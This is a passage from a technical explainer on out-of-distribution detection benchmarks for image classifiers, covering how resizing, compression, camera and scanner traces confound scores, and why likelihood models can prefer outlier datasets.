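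### What each goal implies for a benchmark score

The correct response to an image under each goal is as follows.

| Image | Flag new classes | Flag mistakes | Flag any departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, familiar camera, right prediction | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, familiar camera, wrong prediction | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Known class, new camera, right prediction | Accept | Accept | Flag |
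| Known class, new camera, wrong prediction | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Novel class, either camera | Flag | Flag | Flag |

If the zoom counts as a new camera, the ostrich belongs in the third row. An alarm would be a mistake for someone looking for new classes or wrong predictions, but correct for someone who wants to detect any departure from the training data. If the classifier had called the ostrich a crane, an alarm would also have been correct for someone looking for wrong predictions, but still not for someone looking for new classes.

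A cross-dataset benchmark has no images from the third and fourth rows, where the right response to a new camera depends on the goal. An alarm on any of its novel images is correct under every goal, but a high score is still more useful for some goals than for others.

For new-class detection, the score is ambiguous because the detector could be reacting to the novel classes or to the source. For failure detection, the score can be misleading because the test contains no correct predictions from a new source, so it doesn't penalize a detector for flagging them. Yang and colleagues set thresholds that reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. At those thresholds, MSP also discarded 41.9% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and a nearest-neighbour detector discarded 83.1%. The risk of a misleading score is smaller when the classifier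 fails on nearly everything from the new source, as it did with the quick drawings.

The score is easier to defend if the goal is to flag any departure from the training data. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both subject and processing, so an alarm is correct whichever difference triggered it. But the score still doesn't show that the detector responds to novel classes. A novel class photographed with the familiar camera is also a departure, and the invented Detector 2, which reacts mostly to an image's source, flagged only 9% of such images.

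### Is there a line between the two kinds of shift?

All of this assumes that we can tell a new class from a known class with a new appearance. Yang and colleagues show why this can be hard with the example of a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could be a new class or just an animal that looks different from those in training. To deal with this when they built ImageNet-OOD, they treated each known class as a broader category that still kept the known classes separate, and chose novel classes from outside those categories.

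Failure detection has the same problem. Whether a classifier is wrong to label the cat "dog" depends on whether that label means dogs or animals in general.

Long and colleagues propose to draw the line using the differences between the training classes. In the simplest version, each class $i$ is a cloud of points around a centre $\mu_i$, with the same spread for every class. For $k$ classes, the semantic difference space is

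$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

It contains every direction that can be built from differences between class centres. All directions perpendicular to it make up the covariate space.

Suppose one feature measures how animal-like a shape is and a second measures how pointed its ears are. Dogs are centred at (1, 0) and vehicles at (−1, 0), so $S$ is the first axis. Cats, centred at (1, 3), differ from dogs by (0, 3), which has no component in $S$. House numbers, centred at (0, 0), differ from dogs by (−1, 0), which lies entirely in $S$.

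Long and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, a linear classifier gives no weight to directions outside $S$. Its outputs then have the same distribution for cats and dogs, so a detector that uses only those outputs has an AUROC of 50% for cats against dogs, no matter how much their ears differ. In this sense, some images that a benchmark labels as OOD are undetectable in principle.

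Researchers trained two classifiers on the same 100 dog breeds. One learned each breed as a separate class, and the other learned all the breeds as a single class, alongside 99 classes that weren't dogs. They then tested how well detectors could distinguish 26 unseen breeds from the known ones. MSP had an AUROC of 74.0% with separate breeds but 51.4% with the merged class, where all 15 detectors scored between 50.0% and 53.0%. They conclude that an unseen breed is a fair OOD test for an ImageNet-1K classifier, which learns many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only one class for dogs.

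The theory is less secure for deep networks. The proof for the nonlinear case assumes, among other things, that the input factors vary independently, and Long and colleagues call it a conceptual extension of the linear one. Some of their results also show detectors reacting to changes that should lie outside $S$. For example, MSP separated the digitally corrupted images in ImageNet-C from the ImageNet originals with an AUROC of 78.6%. Long and colleagues suggest that training may have brought unintended factors into the semantic difference space.

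By definition, any feature whose average differs between classes contributes to $S$, including the hand that holds a ringneck snake, or camera characteristics if one class was photographed with a different camera model. The semantic difference space therefore describes what a classifier can react to. Deciding whether it should react to the camera still requires Ahmed and Courville's appeal to the task.

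A benchmark has to specify how broad its classes are. If a class includes only dogs, a cat is novel, but a dog photographed with another camera is not. The uncertainty is mostly about the class, since the camera, resizing and compression are facts about how somebody made the file. Saving a picture of a dog as a low-quality JPEG doesn't put it in a new class, however broad the classes are. The selection of images is harder to separate from their content, because a dataset of close-ups shows different things from a dataset of wide views. Researchers can still compare known and novel classes within the same set of close-ups, without deciding what kind of shift a close-up is.

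## What traces do capture, resizing and alignment leave in images?

Acquisition artefacts are measurable traces that a pipeline leaves in the data regardless of their content. The confound matters only if images carry these artefacts and networks can use them. One way to test this is to train a network to identify which dataset an image comes from.

### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Saleknia and Sabokrou report that Torralba and Efros computed simple descriptors for images from 12 datasets and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell the datasets apart. Its accuracy was well above chance, which Torralba and Efros attributed to differences in scenes, photographic style and framing.

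Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and three web collections. YFCC comes from the photo site Flickr, CC holds captioned images from across the web, and DataComp comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. No class list separates these collections, so they should be harder to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and SVHN. After training on a million images from each, a network assigned 84.7% of new images to the right collection, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When Liu and He instead drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC, accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, so the high accuracy came from differences between the collections.

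Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, the lowest accuracy was 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, so it makes sense that a network would confuse them.

Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning each judged 100 images in the game and could browse the training images for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters, far fewer than usual, reached 72.4%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the collections differ in ways that are simple to compute and hard to see. Some visible cues are simple too (three volunteers mentioned DataComp's white backgrounds), and a network trained on three million images can learn how common each cue is far more exactly than a person can by browsing.

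Liu and He doubted that low-level traces were the main cause. They trained new networks after damaging all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 78.4% at a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels. They argued that such damage should disrupt the traces of JPEG compression and colour processing. But it may leave other traces, and the networks could have relied on those instead.

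### Content differs too

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested which kinds of information are enough to tell the same three collections apart. They reduced each image to one kind of information, then trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What remains of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
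| The image after compression and reconstruction by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| A computer-written caption of a paragraph | 66.1% |
| A computer-written caption of one sentence | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
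| The average colour | 48.5% |

The captions give the clearest evidence that the collections differ in content. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" can hardly carry traces of compression, yet classifiers using only captions still identified the right collection almost two times in three. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many products and digital graphics. A captioning network might preserve a few traces, for example by describing a small picture as blurry, but this is unlikely to account for an accuracy 30 points above chance.

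Other results are harder to interpret. Fine detail includes interpolation traces but also fur and lettering. YFCC's images are darker than the other two collections' images, which could be due to their subjects or to how people processed them. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled the patches, accuracy stayed close to 82%. The classifier therefore doesn't need the layout of the whole scene, but each patch can still show both texture and parts of objects.

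Passing images through the autoencoder caused a small loss of 4.6 points, and Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that low-level differences matter less than content. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, which should remove many faint traces. But it may keep a blurry image blurry, which would preserve a trace of low resolution.

These accuracies can't be converted into shares of the accuracy on whole images, because one image can contain more than one kind of evidence. If captions alone gave 64% and processing traces alone gave 80%, whole images could still give 82%.

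### What interpolation does to noise

Resizing, rotating or shifting an image requires brightness values at points between the original pixels, which software estimates by interpolation. Even linear interpolation, which simply takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels, leaves a trace.

Take one row of pixels $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ and shift it by half a pixel. Each new value is the average of two neighbours:

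$$y_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i + x_{i+1})$$

If brightness rises steadily along the row, this average is exactly right, so smooth content comes through unharmed. Noise does not. Suppose each pixel also contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the noise in every other pixel. The noise in the new pixel then has variance

$$\text{Var}(y_i) = \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

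so half the variance is gone. The new neighbours $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$ also share an old pixel, $x_{i+1}$, which enters both with a weight of ½. The covariance of their noise is therefore $\sigma^2/4$, and their correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma^2/2} = 0.5$$

Before the shift it was zero. New pixels that are two steps apart share no old pixel, so their noise remains uncorrelated.

For a shift by a fraction $a$ of a pixel, the weights are $1-a$ and $a$. The noise variance is multiplied by $(1-a)^2 + a^2$, and the correlation between neighbours is $a(1-a)$ divided by that same factor. A quarter-pixel shift keeps 62.5% of the variance and gives neighbours a correlation of 0.3. A whole-pixel shift leaves no trace. If software rotates an image slightly, the fraction changes gradually across the image, so the noise forms alternating stronger and weaker bands.

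Enlarging an image leaves a stronger trace. If linear interpolation doubles the width, the new pixels fall a quarter and three quarters of the way between old ones, and the noise correlation between neighbours alternates between 0.6 and 0.9. Shrinking correlates neighbours much less. When 640 pixels become 224, successive new pixels lie almost three old pixels apart, so plain linear interpolation never uses the same old pixel twice and the noise stays uncorrelated. Many programs average over a wider area when they shrink an image, which gives a correlation of about 0.25.

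Two photographs can thus both measure 224 × 224 pixels but differ in noise because one was originally small and the other large. The exact figures will differ in practice, since cameras and JPEG compression mix neighbouring pixels before anyone resizes the file.

### Resolution traces in web photographs

Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the three web collections differ in original resolution, with DataComp having the most images around 100 pixels and CC the most around 640. They resized all the images to 224 × 224, trained three kinds of network on 10,000 images per collection, and tested in several experiments whether the original resolution still mattered.

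| Test | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 84.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy when all photographs first shrink to 112 × 112 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy on residual images | 88.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Share of 100-pixel textures placed in DataComp | 80.8% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| Share of 640-pixel textures placed in CC | 51.0% | 49.3% | 57.1% |

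Saleknia and Sabokrou generated the textures in the last two rows with a program. The textures show no objects and belong to none of the collections, so there would be no reason for a network that used only content to favor one. The networks nevertheless assigned most of the small textures to the collection with the most small images. The effect was weaker at 640 pixels, where about half the textures went to one collection, compared with a third under an even split. This fits the calculation, since a 100-pixel image must be enlarged to reach 224 pixels, while a 640-pixel image must be shrunk.

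This is direct evidence that resolution can change a network's output. It doesn't establish how much resolution affects the output for real photographs, because they contain many other cues.

In the second row, every image was shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged to 224 × 224, so all had the same final enlargement. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points. Some of that loss could instead come from reduced visible detail, since a 112 × 112 image has only a quarter of the pixels. Liu and He lost only about 6 points at 64 × 64, but they had 100 times as many training images, which may make a network better at finding whatever cues remain.

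Saleknia and Sabokrou made residual images by shrinking each photograph to 224 × 224, enlarging it back to its original size and taking the difference from the original. The residual contains the detail lost in resizing. Large photographs lose a lot of detail and those already close to 224 × 224 lose almost none, so the residuals make the original resolution easy to infer. All three networks did better on the residuals than on the photographs. But the residuals also contain the edges of objects, so they still carry some of the content.

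### Does failed clustering mean equal content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure the difference in content without the nuisance component. They used the encoder DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. DINOv2 learned, without labels, to produce similar features for different crops and recolourings of the same picture, so its features should depend less on resolution than those of a network trained to identify which dataset an image came from.

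They reduced the features to 20 dimensions and used an algorithm to group the images into three clusters without any information about their origin. Then they matched clusters to collections in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. This accuracy was 46.95% for three collections, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and 31.5% for five, compared with 20%. The same method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find differences in content when they are large. A bigger version of DINOv2 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on the web collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than one would infer from supervised classifiers.

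However, clusters that don't match the collections are weak evidence that the collections have the same content. Two collections could each contain half dogs and half cars, with every image taken outdoors in one and indoors in the other. An algorithm that has to form two clusters may well separate dogs from cars. Each cluster would then hold half of each collection, so the clusters would predict an image's collection with 50% accuracy, even though the setting alone would be enough to sort every image correctly.

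Saleknia and Sabokrou partly address this by trying two to ten clusters. The clusters' agreement with the collections stayed between 6 and 9 on a scale of 0 to 100. That makes a few large hidden groups unlikely, but differences too fine for ten clusters to separate could remain.

One of their own tests shows that clustering can miss a real difference. They used a network to increase the resolution of DataComp images. Clustering could not separate the upscaled images from the originals, with an accuracy of 50.01%, but a linear classifier using the same kind of features reached 76.61%. They count this in favour of clustering, because the two versions show the same things and a measure of content should ignore the change. But clustering could also miss a subtle difference in content, even if the features contained it.

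The captions also suggest that the content of the three collections differs more than the 47% figure implies, since one-sentence descriptions of the same collections give 63.8%. The web collections differ noticeably in both content and resolution, and nobody has yet shown how much of the 84.7% is due to each.

### Camera and compression traces in ordinary networks

A network trained to identify which dataset an image came from learns to use any difference between the datasets. The classifier in an OOD benchmark is usually trained for a different task, so an artefact can affect a detector built on it only if the artefact still changes what the classifier computes.

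Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 pretrained encoders. They applied randomly chosen levels of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing to ImageNet images, so the processing was unrelated to the subject. Then they trained a linear classifier to infer the processing from each encoder's features. Encoders trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about the processing. For some of them, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time when choosing among six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening or three of resizing. Encoders trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, generally retained the least.

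Camera traces are harder to isolate because people use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, which made the subject nearly impossible to recognize. Guessing among the nine camera makers would give an accuracy of 11.1%. Accuracy was above 20% with every CLIP-type encoder and above 30% with some.

They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner by picking the image with the most similar features. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when every candidate came from the other type of camera. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, success could drop below 85%. In those failures, the photograph's features were closer to those of a different object or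 scene taken with the same type of camera than to those of its partner.

This matters for detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from the training data, because a change of camera can move the features. But Ramos and colleagues didn't test such detectors.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that networks keep these traces because they help to predict the class. People photograph football from further away than plots of land, for example, so they use longer lenses. The researchers measured the link between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1K and 0.067 in ImageNet-21K. Both values are small, but networks trained on ImageNet-21K were consistently more sensitive to processing and camera traces. The training recipes also differed a little, so this comparison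 alone doesn't establish the cause.

A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. When the setting was unrelated to the class, the trained network's features contained almost no information about JPEG compression. As the connection grew stronger, the features contained more information about compression, and also about resizing, camera maker and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. With a strong connection, accuracy on ordinary test images fell.

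This fits the semantic difference space of Long and colleagues, in which any feature that differs on average between training classes can affect a classifier's output. It also means the same pair of datasets can be more or less confounded in practice, depending on the classifier's training. Adding random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training made networks much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. Blur alone made them less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera traces.

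### Scanning sites in brain MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain has similar problems, because hospitals use different scanners and settings. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested how well a simple classifier could tell where a scan came from. The main data were scans of 546 people from six sites, collected for research on autism. Rahbar reports accuracy with a correction for chance:

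$$d = \frac{b - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy averaged over sites and $K$ is the number of sites. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%.

The features of a network trained on about 41,000 other brain scans gave a score of 0.948 for site. Rahbar then ran the same test on a copy of the network with random weights and no training at all, and the score was 0.956. The last control used no network. It shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave those directly to the classifier, which scored 0.95. Scores for site were also higher than those for sex, diagnosis or age, none of which exceeded 0.41 at any stage of the networks. (For age the measure is the share of variation explained, so that comparison is rough.)

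The two controls show that the site information was already in the scans and that the networks kept it, rather than learning to recognize sites through training. In the experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, by contrast, networks dropped the JPEG traces when they were of no use for the task. The difference is probably due to the site signal being much coarser. Each of the 12 × 12 × 12 values summarizes a block about 14 millimetres wide, so fine noise can't explain much of the site signal.

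Rahbar did not align the scans to a template, remove the skull or correct uneven brightness. The classifier could therefore have used cues such as the position of the head in the frame, which alignment would largely remove. The experiment shows that the site can be identified from unprocessed scans, but it can't show which traces alignment adds or removes. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and the test on shrunken scans used only one split into training and test data. Rahbar estimates that relying on one split could shift a score by 0.03 to 0.05, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

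Sites also differ in their participants, because each hospital recruits its own. After Rahbar adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis, the site score kept at least 95% of its value, but other differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute. The cleanest way to separate the effects of participants and equipment is to scan the same people at several sites. Rahbar cites a study that did this for recordings of brain activity and found that the effects of each were about as large as those of psychiatric disorders.

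Removing the site signal afterwards can harm a model's performance. Rahbar deleted the directions in feature space that a linear classifier used to identify sites, then had a decoder outline brain structures from what remained. The outlines were scored with Dice, which measures their overlap with reference outlines and is 1 when they match exactly. Deleting the site directions at all stages of the network cut Dice from 0.84 to 0.18, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83, so the site directions also carried information about anatomy.

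### Healthy brains from one collection, tumours from another

Research on detecting brain anomalies is often set up like an OOD benchmark. A model trains only on scans of healthy people, then has to flag tissue that differs from them. The scans of healthy people and patients tend to come from different collections. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six models on 2,976 scans of healthy people from several research collections. Their tumour scans came from BraTS, whose makers had processed the scans of its 369 patients before releasing them.

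Frotscher and colleagues took several steps to make the collections comparable. They aligned the scans to a standard brain atlas, SRI24, using rigid registration, which doesn't stretch them, and the resulting voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measured 1 millimetre. They also scaled brightness to between 0 and 1, cut the scans into slices and cropped the slices to 224 × 224. But the collections still differed in how their scans had been produced.

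| Collection | People | Skull removal | Alignment to SRI24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamCAN, IXI | Healthy, for training | By Frotscher and colleagues | By Frotscher and colleagues |
| BraTS | Tumour patients | By the makers of BraTS | By the makers of BraTS; Frotscher and colleagues only changed the orientation |
| Shifts | Multiple sclerosis patients | By the makers of Shifts | By Frotscher and colleagues, after the makers had already interpolated the scans |
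| ATLAS | Stroke patients | By Frotscher and colleagues, with a second tool where large lesions made the first unreliable | By Frotscher and colleagues |

The Shifts scans had also been denoised and corrected for the bias field, a gradual change in brightness across a scan caused by the scanner. Frotscher and colleagues warn that their data mixed scans with and without this correction, and that skull-removal methods varied between training and test sets. A different tool might leave a thin rim of skull or cut slightly into the brain, and either flaw would appear throughout a collection. For the stroke patients, the choice of tool even depended on lesion size.

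Registration also leaves a trace by reducing noise. Shifting a three-dimensional scan by half a voxel along every axis leaves one eighth (½ × ½ × ½) of the variance of independent noise. After a rotation, the offsets vary from place to place. If they are spread evenly, two thirds of the variance remains along each axis on average, or about 30% across all three.

Aligning two collections to the same atlas doesn't remove this difference in noise if one has been interpolated more times, even when the brains line up perfectly. Two successive half-voxel shifts along one dimension give each new voxel the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. The noise variance then falls to 37.5% of its original value, compared with 50% after one shift, and the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

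These traces are a risk, but their effect has not yet been measured. In their main experiments, Frotscher and colleagues compare scanners, lesions, age and sex, but they don't vary skull removal, bias correction or the number of interpolations. BraTS contains only tumour patients, so it provides no known-class scans of healthy people processed through the same pipeline.

How serious the risk is depends on whether the benchmark scores voxels or whole scans. Frotscher and colleagues measure how well the flagged voxels overlap with the actual lesion, again using Dice. A model that reacted to a trace running through the whole brain would flag healthy tissue too, which would lower its score. The trace would help if the task were only to identify which scans come from patients. In *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025) note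 that a significant share of medical studies score whole images this way.

Frotscher and colleagues measured two effects of the source, the first of which was the effect of an unfamiliar scanner. They split the stroke patients by whether their scanner also appeared in the training data, and compared patients with lesions of similar volume. When lesions were large, most methods that reconstruct a healthy version of the scan did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Methods that compare features were mostly unaffected. An unfamiliar source lowered the score here because models were scored on how well they located the lesion, so detecting a new scanner didn't help.

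The second effect appeared in healthy people, for whom nearly every alarm is false. Across three test groups, the false alarm rate was generally highest on scans from older machines with a weaker magnetic field and lowest on scans that resembled the training data. Differences between the people may have contributed, since in another healthy group all the methods raised more false alarms for older people and for men.

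Some researchers avoid using a second dataset by treating slices without a visible lesion from patients' scans as healthy. This keeps the scanner and the processing the same. Frotscher and colleagues object that these slices still come from a diseased brain, so a model trained on them may learn an inaccurate representation of healthy tissue.

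## Can a detector that knows nothing about classes pass the test?

Networks can pick up traces of resizing, compression and scanning site, but these traces may not be enough to pass an OOD benchmark. A direct way to find out is to run a detector that has no information about classes, such as Ahmed and Courville's mixture model of CIFAR-10's pixel colours. Their description of it is brief. On its simplest reading, each colour channel has one weighted sum of three bell curves, which serves every position in the image, and the log-probability of an image is

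$$\log p(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i} \log \sum_{k=1}^{3} \pi_{ck}\,\mathcal{N}(x_{ci};\, \mu_{ck}, \sigma_{ck}^2)$$

Here $x_{ci}$ is the value of pixel $i$ in channel $c$, and $\pi_{ck}$, $\mu_{ck}$ and $\sigma_{ck}^2$ are the weight, mean and variance of the $k$-th bell curve. This model has only 24 free parameters. Shuffling an image's pixels does not change its score, so the model cannot recognize a frog or a bedroom.

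### Good scores on other datasets, chance on a new class

Ahmed and Courville tested the mixture on the five outlier sets that Liang and colleagues introduced, and on CIFAR-10 with one class at a time held out of training. If they used the usual test sets, chance AP is about 50% for the outlier sets and 10% for a held-out class, so the raw AP figures for the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

To put them on the same footing, imagine that the test contains nine copies of every CIFAR-10 image, which brings the outliers down to 10%. Each threshold then produces nine times as many false alarms for the same number of hits, and a precision of $p$ becomes

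$$\frac{p}{p + 9(1-p)}$$

AP is an average of precisions, and this function is convex, so the new AP can't be lower than the value the formula gives for the old AP. (iSUN is slightly smaller and needs only about eight copies.)

| Outliers | AP of the pixel mixture | Chance level | AP if chance were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% | 50% | at least 98% |
| iSUN | 99.21% | 47% | at least 94% |
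| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% | 50% | at least 92% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% | 50% | at least 77% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% | 50% | at least 13% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten | 11.17% | 10% | 11.17% |

The mixture is nearly useless at detecting a new class from the same source, a task on which MSP averages 34.92%, but it does very well on four of the five outlier datasets. A high score on those four therefore doesn't require the ability to distinguish classes.

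The table doesn't establish that the mixture relied on acquisition artefacts. Scenes may have different colours from animals and vehicles, regardless of who photographed them. Colour could then separate LSUN from CIFAR-10 even though it is little help in identifying which CIFAR-10 class is new.

### A fault in the resized images

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found a more specific problem with the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, which contain artificial noise. They attribute the noise to incorrect resizing but don't identify the faulty step. The software may have shrunk the photographs without averaging, which would put pixels side by side that were far apart in the original.

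To test how much this noise gives away, they computed the total variation of each image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. Their smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average for the training images, so it flags images that are unusually rough or unusually smooth. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the expected squared difference between two neighbours by $2\sigma^2$ in each channel, whatever the picture shows.

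Tack and colleagues then built replacements, called LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), using the standard resizing function in the PyTorch library. LSUN (FIX) contains 1,000 images from each of LSUN's ten kinds of scene. ImageNet (FIX) contains 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliner and ambulance.

The next table compares the smoothness score with three trained detectors. MSP uses an ordinary classifier trained with CIFAR-10's labels. The other two use networks trained without labels. One, which I call the rotation network, learns to identify the rotation and shift applied to an image. The other, CSI, proposed by Tack and colleagues, learns to match altered copies of the same image and to tell rotated copies from upright ones. All figures are AUROCs.

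| Outliers | Smoothness score | MSP | Rotation network | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 90.5% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 89.2% |

A detector using one number per image did better than MSP with a trained classifier on both of the old resized sets, but fell to about chance on the new versions. It was also near chance on CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it came within three points of MSP.

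The LSUN comparison is more convincing than the ImageNet one because both LSUN versions show the same ten kinds of scene. When resized properly, those scenes are no easier to pick out by roughness than CIFAR-10's own test images, so their content is unlikely to explain the 95.7%. The ImageNet comparison also changes the content, from 200 classes to 26. Resizing the same photographs in two ways would have been a cleaner experiment, but Tack and colleagues did not do this in either comparison.

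### An available cue may go unused

If MSP had relied mainly on the noise, its score should have collapsed as well, but it fell by only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet. Because of the faulty resizing, a detector could pass these tests without any knowledge of classes, but MSP evidently got most of its score in some other way.

The rotation network lost 11.2 and 7.5 points. It was ahead of MSP on both old sets but behind it on both new ones. The photographs changed along with the resizing, so some of these losses could have causes other than the resizing. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the noise had helped the rotation network more than it helped MSP.

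CSI lost 7.2 and 4.3 points but stayed ahead. It is trained without labels, but it can't count as a detector that knows nothing about classes. A linear classifier that Tack and colleagues trained on its features classified 90.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training a network to match copies of an image can evidently teach it a good deal about objects. The pixel mixture and the smoothness score don't use any knowledge of objects, so they are more useful as controls.

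Recent papers such as *DAVIS* still test on resized LSUN, and any that use the original files also use their noise.

### Why the cropped scenes escaped

The pixel mixture failed on the cropped LSUN images, probably because they are so uniform that their pixel values fall well within CIFAR-10's range. A probability model can then assign these images a higher probability than its own training data.

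A single normal distribution is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the model has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the new data have the same mean but variance $\tau^2$. Their average log-density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term subtracts half a unit for the training data, for which $\tau = \sigma$, but only an eighth of a unit for data with half the spread. The model therefore assigns the less spread-out data a higher density on average, even though its training set contained nothing like them.

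Ahmed and Courville chose their edge rule after seeing how little structure the crops had, and it reached an AP of about 87.5% on them. This result shows that the set contains an easy cue, but the rule isn't a general-purpose detector. It would probably fail on the resized LSUN images, which are too rough rather than too smooth.

In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, MSP had an AUROC of at least 94.1% on all five sets, including the cropped scenes. It therefore can't have been using the same information as the pixel mixture. But it could have been responding to the weak edges, so its success on the crops doesn't show that it detected the absence of animals and vehicles.

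### Models that preferred the outliers

The same problem affects much larger models. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow assigned higher probability to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and they found similar reversals with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing images but only 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A model trained on celebrity faces assigned higher probability to SVHN than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher probability to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet.

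They also looked for a fault in Glow. Its log-probability is the sum of one term for where an image lands in the model's internal space and another for how much the model stretches the space around the image. SVHN's advantage came from the stretching term, but SVHN still got a higher probability when they rebuilt Glow to make that term the same for every image. Stopping the training early didn't help either.

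A narrower spread can't be the whole explanation. Under a single normal distribution, even one that models the correlations between pixels, it can give an advantage of at most 0.72 bits per dimension, but Glow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was 1.075 bits.

These models separate the datasets well, but in the wrong direction. Tack and colleagues cite an earlier result in which Glow has an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN. Flagging the images with the highest probability instead would raise that to 91.7%, again without any knowledge of classes.

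Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the reversal to image backgrounds. Their model, a PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST its log-probability was highly correlated with the share of pixels that are exactly zero, meaning black background. If an image consists of a background $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and the two are independent, then

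$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S)$$

and an easily predicted background can outweigh an unfamiliar object. Their remedy is to train a second model on images with randomly altered pixels, as Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, describe. The alterations spoil the object but roughly preserve the background statistics. The new score is the difference between the two models:

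$$LR(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_b}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_b$ the background model. If both rate the background equally, it cancels. For MNIST against Fashion-MNIST the AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6%.

Part of this gain is a change of direction, since reversing the original score would already have given 90.9%. *Resultant* (2024) explains why the method needn't work elsewhere. Subtracting the background model changes the average gap between ID and OOD scores by

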